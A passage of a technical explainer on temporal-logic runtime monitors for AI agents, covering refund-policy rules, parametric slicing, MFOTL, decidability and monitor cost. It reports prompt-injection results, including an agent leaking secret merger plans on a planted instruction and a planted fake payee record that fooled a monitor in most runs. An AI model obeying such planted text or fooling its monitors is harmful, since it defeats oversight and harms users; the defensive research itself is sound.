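| Payment method | yes | if opening the order returns the original method |
| Total | no | 30 days of refunds do not fit in a 24-hour history |
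| Two persons | only with extra fields | a session contains one caller's events |
| Courtesy | no | depends on the meaning of the email |
| Equal treatment | no | compares different sessions |

Rewriting the notice rule with past operators does not help in AgentCore, because the past version looks for a refund more than 24 hours old, which AgentCore has already deleted. AgentCore also checks rules only when a request arrives, so an agent that sends no requests would never trigger the check. The retailer can use Dogwood to forbid the next refund while an email is due, but needs a separate monitor with a clock to find customers who have waited too long.

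For the total rule, the payment system can keep each customer's 30-day total, since it has to keep records of refunds anyway, and return it when the agent looks up the customer. The gateway or the payment system can then add the pending refund to that total and compare the sum with $500, without needing a long event history. The retailer could instead set a cap of $500 in 24 hours and give each customer a lasting session ID, but that would be a much weaker rule, since a customer could receive about $15,000 in 30 days.

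AgentCore complicates the two-person rule because it identifies a session by the session ID and the caller's identity together. If the manager approves a refund by calling the gateway directly, the approval goes into the manager's session and the agent's rules cannot use it. The agent has to ask for approval through a tool, and the tool's response has to name the approver. AWS's "count" cannot check that two different people approved, because it counts two approvals by the same person as two.

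Some of these limits belong to AgentCore and may not apply elsewhere. InfoQ reported that when AWS released Dogwood, its interpreter was only for testing, and companies needed AgentCore to use the language in production. AWS has since introduced the Dogwood Local Engine, described as temporal governance for agent actions, and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood. AWS also plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, such as the notice rule.

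### Working hours, calendars and clocks

Metric operators measure the time between events. Hublet and colleagues note that their logic cannot refer to absolute times such as "9 a.m." or "December". Working hours are still easy to handle, because "this refund happened between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m." is a predicate on one event. AgentCore treats such tests as ordinary Cedar conditions on the current time, separate from temporal conditions.

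A limit of "at most $500 per calendar month" differs from "at most $500 in 30 days" because it allows $500 on January 31 and another $500 on February 1. To check the monthly limit, the retailer can log a "new month" event and add up the refunds for which ¬new_month S refund(c, a, n) is true. AWS plans to add windows with fixed calendar boundaries to Dogwood.

A business day is not a fixed number of hours. If the email is due within one business day, a refund paid at 3 p.m. on Friday gives the agent until 3 p.m. on Monday, or Tuesday if Monday is a holiday. The program that writes the log can look up the company's calendar, work out when the email for refund n is due, and schedule a clock event due(n) for that time. The rule then becomes G(due(n) → O email(n)), which needs no time window. But the rule now depends on the calendar, so a missing holiday will cause false alarms even if the formula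 is correct.

A 24-hour window is the same in every time zone if every system records times in UTC, the global time standard. A deadline of "by the end of the next day" has to specify the customer's day or the retailer's, because their time zones may differ. "The same time tomorrow" can differ from 24 hours later when the clocks change. In New York, clocks went back an hour on November 1, 2026, so the 24-hour window for a refund paid at 3 p.m. the day before ended at 2 p.m.

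Finally, the payment and email systems' clocks may be out of sync. Suppose the payment clock is two minutes fast and the agent pays a refund when the correct time is 2:58 p.m. The payment system logs it at 3:00. An email sent at 2:59 the next day misses the 24-hour deadline by a minute, but the logged gap is 23 hours and 59 minutes, so the monitor misses the violation. If the payment clock were slow instead, the monitor could report an on-time email as late.

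If the two clocks never differ by more than two minutes, the verdict is certain whenever the recorded gap is under 23 hours 58 minutes or over 24 hours 2 minutes. The monitor should return "unknown" for gaps between those limits. The retailer can also tell the agent to send its emails within 23 hours, which makes doubtful cases rare. For rules checked before a call, it is simpler to have one gateway timestamp every event as it passes through. The timestamps then include any delay in reaching the gateway, but they all come from the same clock.

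## Rules that depend on data values

The formula used so far for single-use approvals, G(large → Y(¬large S approve)), lets an approval for one order permit a refund on another. The retailer intends each large refund to need an approval for the same order. Expressing this rule requires a variable that has the same value in the approval and the refund.

The gap also occurs in published policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for customer-service agents and enforces them with a system named FORGE. The airline rules let an agent change a reservation only after the user confirms, but the confirmation can come anywhere earlier in the conversation and need not concern the same reservation, so a passenger who agrees to one change counts as having confirmed all later ones. Under the stricter retail rules, an earlier confirmation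 counts only if it concerned the same order and the agent's proposal matched the action.

There are two main ways to handle variables. Both can be followed on one trace, in which each refund exceeds $100:

1. open 4021
2. open 5310
3. approve 4021
4. refund 5310
5. approve 5310
6. refund 4021

The formula without variables accepts this trace because an unused approval comes before each refund. But nobody had approved the refund on order 5310 when the agent paid it.

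### Splitting the trace by value

Parametric trace slicing divides a trace into a shorter trace for each value and runs an ordinary monitor on each one. Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, worked out the general theory. For the approval rule, it takes three steps:

1. Choose the parameter, which here is the order.
2. For each order, keep only the events that carry its number, then drop the number.
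3. Check the formula without variables on each of these slices.

The slice for order 4021 is open, approve, refund, which satisfies the formula. The slice for order 5310 is open, refund, approve, which violates it at the refund. The monitor can pass each event to the right slice as it arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for the whole trace.

A rule may have several parameters, such as an order and a payment method. Reger (2017), in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis*, defines the slice for a combination of values as every event whose own values all belong to that combination. An event with no values goes into every slice. A monitor can therefore check separately for each order that the agent confirms a refund by email before closing the session, even though the "close" event has no order number.

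Since the monitor on each slice never handles the parameters, it can be of any kind. Roşu and Chen give examples with regular expressions, temporal logic, grammars that need a stack, and a small program that calculates how often each action succeeds. The retailer could slice by customer and use a similar program to add up each customer's refunds.

Slices can also end at different times. Reger proposes adding an event to the trace when a value can no longer occur, so that the monitor can reach a final verdict on that value's slice. The proposal is for Java programs and had not yet been implemented, but the idea also applies to orders. If the retailer logs an event when it archives an order, the monitor can determine whether the agent eventually confirmed that order's refund, without waiting for the session to end.

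### Computing a table of violations

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) puts the variables inside the formula. MonPoly, the monitor by Basin and colleagues, searches for values that break the rule, so it evaluates the rule's negation. If refund(o) stands for a large refund on order o, the formula is:

refund(o) ∧ ¬Y(¬refund(o) S approve(o))

For each part of the formula, the monitor computes a table of the values that make it true. The part ¬refund(o) S approve(o) gives the orders with an unused approval. At each event, the monitor does the following:

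1. List the orders refunded at this event.
2. Remove those that had an unused approval after the preceding event.
3. Report any order that remains.
4. Update the table of unused approvals by deleting refunded orders and adding approved ones.

Here are both methods on the six events. Under slicing, each order's monitor has one bit, which is 1 while an approval is unused:

| Event | Slicing: bit for 4021 | Slicing: bit for 5310 | MFOTL: orders with an unused approval | MFOTL: orders reported |
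|---|---|---|---|---|
| open 4021 | 0 | not started | none | none |
| open 5310 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| approve 4021 | 1 | 0 | 4021 | none |
| refund 5310 | 1 | 0, violation | 4021 | 5310 |
| approve 5310 | 1 | 1 | 4021, 5310 | none |
| refund 4021 | 0 | 1 | 5310 | none |

Both methods report a violation for order 5310 at the fourth event. The later approval doesn't undo that violation, but it would allow another refund on the same order. If approvals expire after 24 hours, the MFOTL monitor stores the time of each order's latest approval and deletes rows whose approval is more than 24 hours old.

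Both methods also prevent the earlier false alarm when two approvals in a row are for different orders. Two approvals for the same order would still be a problem, because the table has only one row per order. Adding the approval number as a second variable solves this by giving each approval its own row.

### What the two methods can express

Both slicing and MFOTL can express the payment-method rule. Let paid(o, m) be the event recorded when the agent opens order o and its record lists payment method m, and let refund(o, m) be a refund of order o to method m. Under slicing, the parameters are the order and the method, and the formula for each slice is G(refund → O paid). If the customer paid for order 4021 by Visa and the agent refunds it to a gift card, the slice for 4021 and the gift card contains a refund event but no paid event, so the monitor reports a violation. In MFOTL, the violations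 are the pairs (o, m) that satisfy refund(o, m) ∧ ¬O paid(o, m).

Agents do try to send refunds to the wrong place. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on simulated retail tasks. The rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile, and the agents had the same policy in their prompts. Over 1,368 runs, FORGE blocked 153 calls, 24 of which involved the destination of a refund.

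The two-person rule has two readings, and only one suits slicing. That reading forbids the person who requests a refund from approving it. If the trace records these events as request(n, p) and approve(n, p), where n is the refund number and p is the person, slicing by refund and person handles the rule with G ¬(O request ∧ O approve). If Ann requests and approves refund 17, the two events fall into the same slice and violate the formula. If Bob approves it instead, the events fall into different slices, and neither slice violates the formula.

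On the second reading, somebody other than the requester must approve each refund before the agent pays it. This is stricter in one way, because the first reading allows a refund that nobody approves. If we again slice by refund and person and require G(refund → O approve), the monitor can report a violation when everyone followed the rule. Suppose Ann requests refund 17, Bob approves it and the agent pays. The payment event has no person attached, so it goes into both Ann's and Bob's slices. Ann's slice then contains the refund but not Bob's approval, so the monitor reports a violation.

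The formula would need the form "for every refund, there is some person", but slicing applies the same formula to every combination of values. Roşu and Chen name this as the main limitation of their approach, in which parameters must come before the whole rule and cannot appear inside it. They accepted this limitation partly because nested parameters are harder to understand and slow monitors down. Quantified event automata, which Reger and others later developed from slicing, remove a different restriction by letting one call count as several kinds of event.

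MFOTL allows "there is" (∃) inside the formula, so it can express the second reading. The violations are:

refund(n) ∧ ¬∃p ∃q (O request(n, p) ∧ O approve(n, q) ∧ p ≠ q)

Rules like this are common outside refunds too. One of FORGE's policies stops a coding agent from publishing its work until each recent edit has passed a security scan run after that edit.

MFOTL can also compare amounts. Suppose an approval sets a maximum, so that a $180 approval permits a $150 refund. Slicing on its own tests only whether values are equal, so if the amount were a parameter, the approval and the refund would go into different slices. The retailer would have to slice by order alone and run a program on each slice to store the approved amount.

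### Why negation needs a finite list

A monitor that computes tables cannot evaluate every formula. On its own, ¬O approve(o) is true of every order that nobody has approved, including all the order numbers the retailer has never used, so its table would be infinite. For refund(o) ∧ ¬O approve(o), the monitor can start from the refunded orders and remove the approved ones, so the table stays finite.

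Formulas whose syntax guarantees finite tables are called safe-range formulas. Basin and colleagues use a stricter form that a program can translate directly into database operations. Its main conditions are:

- A negated part may use only variables that the part joined to it by "and" already supplies.
- Both sides of an "or" must have the same variables.
- In p S q, every variable in p must also occur in q.
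- A comparison such as a ≤ b may use only variables that another part of the formula already supplies.

They sometimes call these formulas the "monitorable fragment", but this has nothing to do with whether a verdict is always possible.

The rule about maximum amounts shows how easily a sensible formula breaks these conditions. The obvious way to write its violations is:

refund(o, a) ∧ ¬∃b (O approve(o, b) ∧ a ≤ b)

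Inside the brackets, the refund's amount a occurs only in the comparison. To evaluate that part separately, the monitor would have to list every number up to the approved maximum. Repeating the refund inside the brackets solves the problem without changing the meaning:

refund(o, a) ∧ ¬∃b (refund(o, a) ∧ O approve(o, b) ∧ a ≤ b)

Now the monitor starts with the refund, looks up the approvals for its order and compares two known amounts. MonPoly makes some such changes automatically, but its procedure is incomplete. Basin and colleagues describe a more general translation, but it is an open question whether it can be extended to inequalities. A rule writer may therefore have to rewrite formulas by hand, which can introduce mistakes.

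Other monitors avoid the restriction by representing each table as an automaton that accepts the values in it. An automaton can represent some infinite sets, including "every order that nobody has approved". But these monitors support less arithmetic. They can generally only add and compare whole numbers, and none of those that Basin and colleagues survey can compute sums over a table, so they would not suit the retailer's $500 limit.

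### Verdicts that no monitor can always give

For LTL without data, an automaton can report every violation at the earliest possible event. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer et al.) proves that no monitor can do this for all formulas once LTL has variables over data.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about dominoes. Each domino has one string of letters on the top and another on the bottom, and the player has unlimited copies of a few types. The player must determine whether some row of dominoes spells the same string along the top and the bottom. No program can do this for every set of dominoes.

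A formula φ with variables can describe such a row, so that some trace satisfies φ only if the puzzle has a solution. The rule Xφ requires the trace from the second event onwards to satisfy φ. If the puzzle has no solution, no continuation can satisfy this rule, so it is already permanently violated after the first event. A monitor that always reported such violations could determine, for every domino puzzle, whether it has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

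The result concerns predictions about the future, and evaluating a formula on the events recorded so far is still decidable. Bauer and colleagues built a monitor whose final verdicts are always correct, although it sometimes gives no verdict when one exists. When their monitor reaches a condition on "every refund in this event", it starts a smaller monitor for each refund, with the values filled in. These work separately, so they would miss conflicts such as the earlier one between an email opt-out and a refund confirmation.

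Data values cause little difficulty in monitoring the approval, payment-method and two-person rules. These rules depend only on the past, so the monitor can check each proposed refund with the data it already has. Data values cause more difficulty earlier, when the retailer looks for conflicts between its rules. If the rules don't refer to data values, a program can always determine whether some trace satisfies all of them. Basin and colleagues note that this question is undecidable for MFOTL, so a search for conflicts between rules with variables may never finish.

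Arithmetic can cause the same problem without any quantifiers. Suppose every event contains two unbounded whole numbers, x and y, and a rule can test whether either number is zero or require it to increase or decrease by 1 in the next event. Marvin Minsky showed that two such counters can simulate any computer program. A rule could require the trace to follow a given program step by step until the program stops. If the program never stops, the rule is violated from the start, but no monitor can detect this for every program, because that would solve the halting problem.

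Checking arithmetic on events that have already happened is still easy. Limiting the values also restores decidability. A customer's remaining allowance x, counted in cents from $0 to $500, has only 50,001 possible values, so a finite automaton can in principle track them all.

### Following data through copies

Some rules depend on where information came from. Suppose nothing derived from the retailer's customer file may leave the company, however many times the agent has copied or summarized it. A formula can check whether the agent is sending a direct copy of the file, and a longer one can check for a copy of a copy. But no such formula covers every case, because each has a fixed length and the agent can make any number of successive copies.

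Adding the usual temporal operators doesn't let a formula follow chains of copies of any length, for much the same reason that LTL cannot express "every second refund is audited". Suppose the agent has two files, A and B, and only A is secret. In each round it copies both to new files, again named A and B, and sometimes swaps which copy gets which name. After the last round, A contains the secret exactly when the number of swaps is even. A formula that could follow chains of any length could therefore distinguish even from odd numbers of swaps, which first-order temporal logic cannot do without recursion or counting.

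Recursion means that a definition can refer to itself. FORGE's rules use Datalog, a database language built for such definitions. In this slightly simplified example, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event carries a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on an earlier event that carries one. The engine applies the second rule repeatedly until it finds no more events that carry a secret. This always ends because a trace contains finitely many events. The last rule then blocks any action that would send a secret outside the company.

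Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to test a rule that blocks an external email only if the email depends on both secret data and an untrusted document. The document contained an instruction to send secret merger plans to an outsider, and the agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, and in none when it ran with FORGE. It still completed all five harmless tasks with FORGE.

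Temporal logic can have recursion as well. Two monitors in the MonPoly family accept definitions such as this one:

derived(f) := secret(f) ∨ ∃g (copy(g, f) ∧ Y O derived(g))

The definition may refer to itself only at earlier events. This restriction causes no problem here, because a file has to exist before anyone can copy it. Datalog doesn't have this restriction, but it also has no built-in notion of time. Palumbo and colleagues say that rate limits and deadlines in FORGE require manual bookkeeping with timestamps, and suggest adding MFOTL's operators.

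Deciding what counts as a dependency is harder, because a model's output may draw on anything in the conversation. FORGE therefore records each output as depending on every message the model received. After the agent reads one secret file, everything it writes later in that conversation carries the secret label, even an email about opening hours. Recording fewer dependencies would avoid this but could let real leaks through.

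Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with planted instructions. They compared two sets of rules. The first blocks important actions whenever the conversation contains untrusted text, and also restricts where confidential data may go. The second checks individual actions and arguments, for example whether a payment's destination came from the user or another trusted source. Each agent ran on GPT-4o, and its prompt repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results:

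| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Plus a list of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Plus FORGE, labels on the whole conversation | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Plus FORGE, checks on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both sets of FORGE rules stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks with the set that checked each argument. Even with that set, its completion rate on harmless tasks was 21 percentage points lower than with no rules. A company would need to find out which harmless actions its rules block before using the rules on real work.

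### Paying only known payees

Kekatos and colleagues tested a simpler check on a single argument, using AgentDojo's recorded banking tasks. They describe two runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, send money. In the harmless run, the user has an invoice from a supplier, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of a malicious email. Their rule allows a transfer only to a payee already recorded as a sender or recipient in account data:

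G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

They compared it with their general approval rule, which reports every financial action in these traces. A similar rule for office tasks allowed emails only to people already listed in a directory, calendar or other structured record:

| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks caught | False-alarm rate | 95% confidence interval for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
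| Banking | Approval before financial actions | 79.2% | 44.0% | 26.7–62.9% |
| Banking | Known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 11.5–43.4% |
| Office | Approval before sending data | 42.5% | 15.2% | 7.6–28.2% |
| Office | Known recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% | 4.7–23.0% |

(The false-alarm rate of 79.2% given earlier for banking is a different figure, for all five general rules together.)

In banking, the known-payee rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 and still caught most of the attacks, but there were only 25 harmless banking runs. In the office tasks, false alarms fell from 7 to 5 out of 46. The confidence intervals overlap widely.

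To get a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues pooled harmless runs from all the models in AgentDojo's collection. The known-payee rule removed 75 false alarms among 700 banking runs, and the known-recipient rule removed 37 among 1,376 office runs. Neither rule added any. The researchers report that both reductions are highly statistically significant.

The new rules report a violation only where the general ones already did, so the zeros for added false alarms were guaranteed. The size of the reduction in false alarms is more informative. In the pooled banking runs, the false-alarm rate fell by about 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-4o alone. The pooled runs repeat the same few tasks with different models, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of banking work.

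The rule is only as reliable as the list of known payees. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to the material the agent reads, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as an earlier payee. The monitor then accepted the transfer in 94% of the 403 banking runs it had previously reported. The same trick worked in 99% of 203 office runs. Mentioning the attacker in ordinary prose had no effect, because the monitor collected names only from text formatted as a record.

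They fixed this by trusting a name only if it came in the response to a look-up the agent had made. This takes another variable, t, which links each response to its call. With the change, none of the planted lines worked. The monitor caught the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms as before, so without an attacker the two versions would have looked equally good. The fix does not protect against someone who can forge the look-up call or control the tool that answers it.

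### Facts kept outside the trace

A rule can use facts that are not in the trace. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a phone app that may text only people in the user's contacts. The trace contains each text message and the recipient's number, and a separate program looks up the number in the contact database. FORGE's rules can also use outside data sources for facts such as a file's classification or a person's role. Agent-C, a system for enforcing temporal rules on agents, uses look-ups too.

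The refund agent's monitor could use the same method to look up an order's original payment method, a customer's 30-day total, or whether an order is under fraud investigation. This keeps the trace short and avoids relying on what the agent has written. But databases change, which causes two problems.

Many databases store only the present state. Suppose a rule requires the approver of a refund to have been a manager at the time of approval. If the monitor waits until the refund to look up the approver's role, the person may have changed jobs. The monitor should look up the role when the approval arrives, keep the answer, and record it in the trace with its time and source. Otherwise, an auditor who replays the log a year later will query the database as it is then and may get a different verdict from the same events.

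The second problem is that a fact can change between the check and the action. The monitor may find that an order is not under investigation, and an investigator may flag it a second later, just before the refund goes through. Two sessions can also interfere with each other, as with the simultaneous transfers described earlier. If a customer has received $300 in refunds in the last 30 days and two agents each propose another $150, both look-ups return $300 and both refunds go through, for a total of $600.

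Recording more events would not prevent this, because each trace is correct when the monitor reads it. As with single-use approvals, the payment system has to repeat the check and pay in one step that nothing can interrupt. It could also give each customer's record a version number that increases with every refund. The monitor would send the version number it checked, and the payment system would refuse to pay if the number had changed. The second agent's refund would then fail, and a new check would find the total at $450 and block the refund.

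## What parametric monitoring costs

When a rule ties each approval to its own order, the monitor has to store orders, so its memory use can grow with the log. For most agents, this still takes few resources compared with running the language model. A designer can usually recognize in advance the kinds of rules and data that cause exceptions.

### Rules without data

A past-time rule that doesn't refer to data values needs a fixed amount of work per event and at most one bit of memory for each temporal operator. A retailer with 200 such rules, each with five temporal operators, would need at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes) per session, or 1.25 megabytes for 10,000 open sessions. The millionth event takes no longer to check than the first. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach call this trace-length independence and require it of any proper monitor.

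Limits on counts also add little overhead if the monitor stores each count as a number. An automaton that counted up to 50 calls to each of three tools would need 51³, or 132,651, states, one for every combination of counts. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, instead keeps ordinary counters outside the automaton and passes it only the true-or-false result of a check, such as whether the agent has made at most 50 calls.

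### How many instances variables create

Under slicing, each combination of values has its own copy of the monitor, called an instance. With k variables and n possible values for each, there can be up to nᵏ instances, so three variables with 1,000 values each allow up to a billion.

Far fewer combinations usually occur than are possible. Suppose the retailer has paid 10,000 refunds, and 50 employees can request or approve them. The stricter two-person rule requires somebody other than the requester to approve each refund. Its three variables are the refund, the requester and the approver, so there are 10,000 × 50 × 50, or 25 million, possible combinations. But if each refund has one requester and one approver, only 10,000 combinations occur. An MFOTL monitor can store them in a table of 10,000 requests and a table of 10,000 approvals, which together take 2 megabytes at 100 bytes a row.

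The weaker reading, which only forbids employees from approving their own requests, has two variables under slicing, the refund and the person. There are 500,000 possible pairs, of which at most 20,000 occur.

A single event can affect every instance of a monitor. If the retailer slices a trace by order, the event that closes the session belongs to every slice. With 10,000 orders in the trace, the monitor has to update 10,000 instances for that one event.

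The amount of work can also depend on the data. Suppose a rule forbids refunding two different customers to the same payment method. If 1,000 customers each receive one refund to their own card, the monitor finds no matches. But if they all choose gift cards and the log records each one only as "gift card", every refund matches all the earlier ones. The monitor then finds 499,500 matching pairs, all of them false alarms. Recording the card numbers would prevent both the extra matching and the false alarms.

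### What a monitor has to remember

A time window limits how far back the monitor has to look. If an agent makes 10 calls a second, the monitor never has to store more than 864,000 events for a rule with a 24-hour window, or about 173 megabytes at 200 bytes per event.

Most rules need much less storage. If a customer's consent expires after 24 hours, the monitor stores only the time of each customer's latest consent, as with expiring approvals. If the 864,000 calls concern 5,000 customers, the table has at most 5,000 rows.

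A running total needs more memory because refunds leave the 30-day window at different times, so the monitor has to store each one separately. The retailer could instead store one subtotal per customer per day. This would limit memory to about 31 numbers per customer, but some refunds would count for up to a day too long.

Without a window, the monitor may have to store every value forever. For example, O approve(o) is true if a manager has ever approved order o. The agent could still propose a refund for any order, so the monitor has to record exactly which ones managers have approved. As with the repeated codes described earlier, N orders allow 2ᴺ possible sets of approved orders, and telling them apart takes at least N bits.

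No algorithm can avoid this growth, but the growth may be slow. Tracking a million orders takes at least 125 kilobytes, and about 100 megabytes if the monitor stores each approval as a 100-byte row. A single-use approval needs less memory than a permanent one because the monitor can delete the row when the agent pays the refund.

For rules about the future, the monitor has to store each case until it is decided. For the notice rule, it stores each refund until the agent sends the email or the 24 hours run out. MonPoly also delays its verdicts according to the formula's future windows. If the retailer combined the approval and notice rules into one formula, MonPoly might report an unapproved refund a day late. Giving each rule its own monitor avoids this delay. TimelyMon, a newer monitor from the same research group, can report violations out of order and therefore often earlier.

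### A fixed rule and a growing rule

For LTL without data, a program can check a finished trace in time proportional to the trace's length times the formula's length. With variables, the time depends on whether only the data grows or the formula grows as well.

A simple method is to work out whether each part of the formula is true for each event and each combination of variable values. With a formula of length m, a trace of t events, and k variables that each take n values, this requires computing at most m × t × nᵏ truth values. For a fixed rule, m and k are constants, so the work grows polynomially with the data. If the rule has two variables, doubling the number of values per variable at most quadruples the work per event, but adding a variable can multiply the work by n.

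Checking a rule against a trace is PSPACE-complete if the rule can be arbitrarily long, even when the trace has only one event. If that event contains just the values 0 and 1, a rule can express any statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", where each variable is 0 or 1 and the rest is ordinary logic. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

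Basin and colleagues conclude that this probably rules out fast parallel algorithms for first-order rules, whereas checking LTL is highly parallelizable. But the hardness comes from long rules with many nested quantifiers. The refund agent's rules have two or three variables and do not change as the log grows, so a company can still expect to benefit from splitting its data across computers.

### Finding rows faster and deleting old ones

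The simplest improvement is an index that maps each refund number to its rows. Without one, the monitor might search every earlier request each time the agent pays a refund. Over 10,000 refunds, it would search about 50 million rows, compared with 10,000 look-ups using the index. Each index takes extra memory, and the monitor may need several, because an index on refund and person together does not help when a payment event contains only the refund number.

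The order of evaluation also affects how much work the monitor does. MonPoly evaluates a formula from its smallest parts upward. For the two-person rule, it can end up matching all earlier requests with all earlier approvals before it considers the refund the agent has just proposed. Starting from the refund leaves only one request and one approval to compare. A rule writer can encourage this order by repeating refund(n) inside the brackets, as in the earlier rule about maximum amounts.

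A monitor can also delete instances that can no longer affect a verdict. JavaMOP, a monitoring tool for Java programs from Roşu's research group, does this when the program can no longer reach an object. No later event can involve that object, so the tool can discard instances that would need such an event to produce a verdict.

Order numbers do not disappear in this way, because someone can type an old one at any time, so the retailer has to declare when a number is finished. If each refund is paid only once, the rule can use ¬paid(n) S request(n, p) instead of O request(n, p), with the same change for approvals. With 200 refunds awaiting payment, the two tables then contain at most 400 rows, however many refunds the agent has paid. If the agent reuses an old refund number, the monitor reports a violation because it no longer stores a request for that number.

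### Storing values more compactly

DejaVu, one of the monitors that Kekatos and colleagues ran on the STAC attacks, stores sets of values as binary decision diagrams. It converts each value to a string of bits, and the diagram tests these bits one by one to determine whether the value is in the set. Suppose order numbers have 13 bits, so they run from 0 to 8,191, and managers have approved every order from 4,096 upward. A table listing the approved orders needs 4,096 rows, but a decision diagram needs only one test, because the approved numbers are exactly those whose first bit is 1.

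A scattered set of orders compresses much less well, and Basin and colleagues warn that these diagrams can need unpredictable amounts of time and memory. Kekatos and colleagues note that DejaVu also needs an extension to handle time windows.

HashMon replaces each long text value with a short, randomly chosen fingerprint. This reduced memory use by a third on a collection of Amazon reviews. But two texts may occasionally get the same fingerprint, which can cause a wrong verdict.

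StaticMon instead generates a separate program for each formula. It is faster than MonPoly on many benchmarks, but the company has to compile a new program whenever a rule changes. VeriMon, whose core algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, is often slower than both. Basin and colleagues attribute this partly to data structures that make the proof easier but cannot be changed in place.

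### Keeping up with a high event rate

Some algorithms need almost no extra memory when events arrive more often. Suppose an approval must be between one and 24 hours old. The latest approval may be too recent while an earlier one is acceptable, so the monitor has to store the times of all approvals from the last hour and of the latest one before that. At 10 approvals a second, it stores 36,001 timestamps. But if the log records times in whole seconds, approvals in the same second are interchangeable, and about 3,600 entries are enough however often approvals arrive.

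Future windows are harder to monitor because the monitor may have to keep a pending verdict for every event. Aerial, a monitor for rules without data, shortens the list of pending verdicts by reporting when two will be the same. If the agent pays two refunds in the same second with no email between them, one later email settles both, so Aerial can link them and store only one. Its memory use grows with the logarithm of the event rate, but the user has to follow the links to find the verdict for a particular refund.

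Hydra gives an ordinary verdict for each event, in order, by reading the log at several places at once. To check the notice rule, one reader looks for refunds while another reads ahead for emails. Hydra can reread an event instead of storing it in memory, but the company has to keep the part of the log between the two readers available. Aerial and Hydra both outperform MonPoly on the rules they accept, but neither can match an approval to an order.

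### Dividing a log between computers

A company can also split a large log and check the pieces in parallel. Splitting by customer works well for the total rule, because one customer's refunds never affect another's total.

Splitting by time is less efficient, because checking a rule may require events from before a piece starts. If the retailer splits a year into 12 monthly pieces, checking the total rule on each piece also requires the preceding 30 days, which nearly doubles the number of events to read. A rule with an unlimited "once" would require all earlier events for every piece.

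In the largest published test, at Google, Basin and colleagues checked two years of logs from about 35,000 computers that accessed sensitive resources. The rules covered the computers' configuration, their software, and time limits on login tokens. The logs contained about 26 billion events and took up 0.4 terabytes compressed. For each rule, they split the logs into 10,000 slices and used 1,000 computers, each running the original version of MonPoly. Checking a rule took between 2 and 12 hours.

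That comes to roughly 600 to 3,600 events per second on each computer, not counting events copied into several slices. The logs grew by an average of only about 410 events per second, which suggests that the 1,000 computers were needed mainly to process two years of logs within hours. One computer still might not have been able to do the whole job, because its tables would have been much larger and activity is never evenly spread.

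When live events are checked in parallel, the program that distributes them can itself become too slow. Basin and colleagues solve this by dividing the stream from each source separately and merging events by timestamp afterwards. This works only for rules whose verdict doesn't depend on the order of events with the same timestamp. It would not work for the identification rule if the agent can find a customer and open an order in the same second.

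### How fast agent monitors are

Checking the four GDPR rules in C-Trace took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event on an ordinary laptop, and 95% of events took at most 3.6 microseconds. Kahani and colleagues compare this with the tens to hundreds of milliseconds that a single model or tool call takes. At the mean of 2.4 microseconds per event, checking a session of 100 events takes less than a quarter of a millisecond. These times cover only rule evaluation, so a slow program for recognizing personal data would add to them.

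*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports similar speeds for agents on simulated missions such as medical evacuation. The median check took 4.9 microseconds, and 99% took at most 13.3. Checks that only did a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds, while those that also computed a shortest path took longer. Each set of missions produced 65,000 measurements by replaying every trace 1,000 times, so the measurements cover only 65 different events.

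ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call on an Apple M4 Pro laptop. Xiao and colleagues compare this with approximate times for other protections against planted instructions. The table adds VIGIL, the monitor for vendor-supplied skills, and scales each figure to 1,000 checks:

| Protection | Time per check | Computing time for 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| C-Trace | 2.4 µs (mean) | 2.4 ms |
| Mission monitor | 5.2 µs (mean) | 5.2 ms |
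| ContrAgent | 0.16 ms | 0.16 s |
| Trained classifier | about 50 ms | about 50 s |
| LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails | about 100 ms | about 100 s |
| VIGIL, solver only | 270 ms | 270 s |
| Language model that selects tools | about 500 ms | about 500 s |

The systems check different rules on different computers, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the first three systems and the rest is too large to have come from the hardware alone.

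### Monitors that use a solver

VIGIL and Agent-C both use Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical constraints, but for different purposes. VIGIL uses it to check whether the recorded events contradict a rule. All the facts are already fixed, so an ordinary program could evaluate the same formula, but Z3 also identifies the events responsible for a violation.

In tests on a server with 16 logical processors, VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace. Drafting the rules with a language model took 4.05 seconds of this, and the solver took 0.27. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest storing the drafted rules for each skill, in which case the solver would account for most of the remaining time.

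VIGIL's total time stayed about the same as traces grew longer, but this is weak evidence about how the solver scales, because drafting took 92.5% of that time. For a rule such as "validate before release", VIGIL gives the solver a condition for each event that refers to all earlier events. A trace of 100 events has 4,950 pairs of an event and an earlier one, and a trace of 1,000 events has 499,500. If the same rule involved no data, a past-time monitor would update one bit per event.

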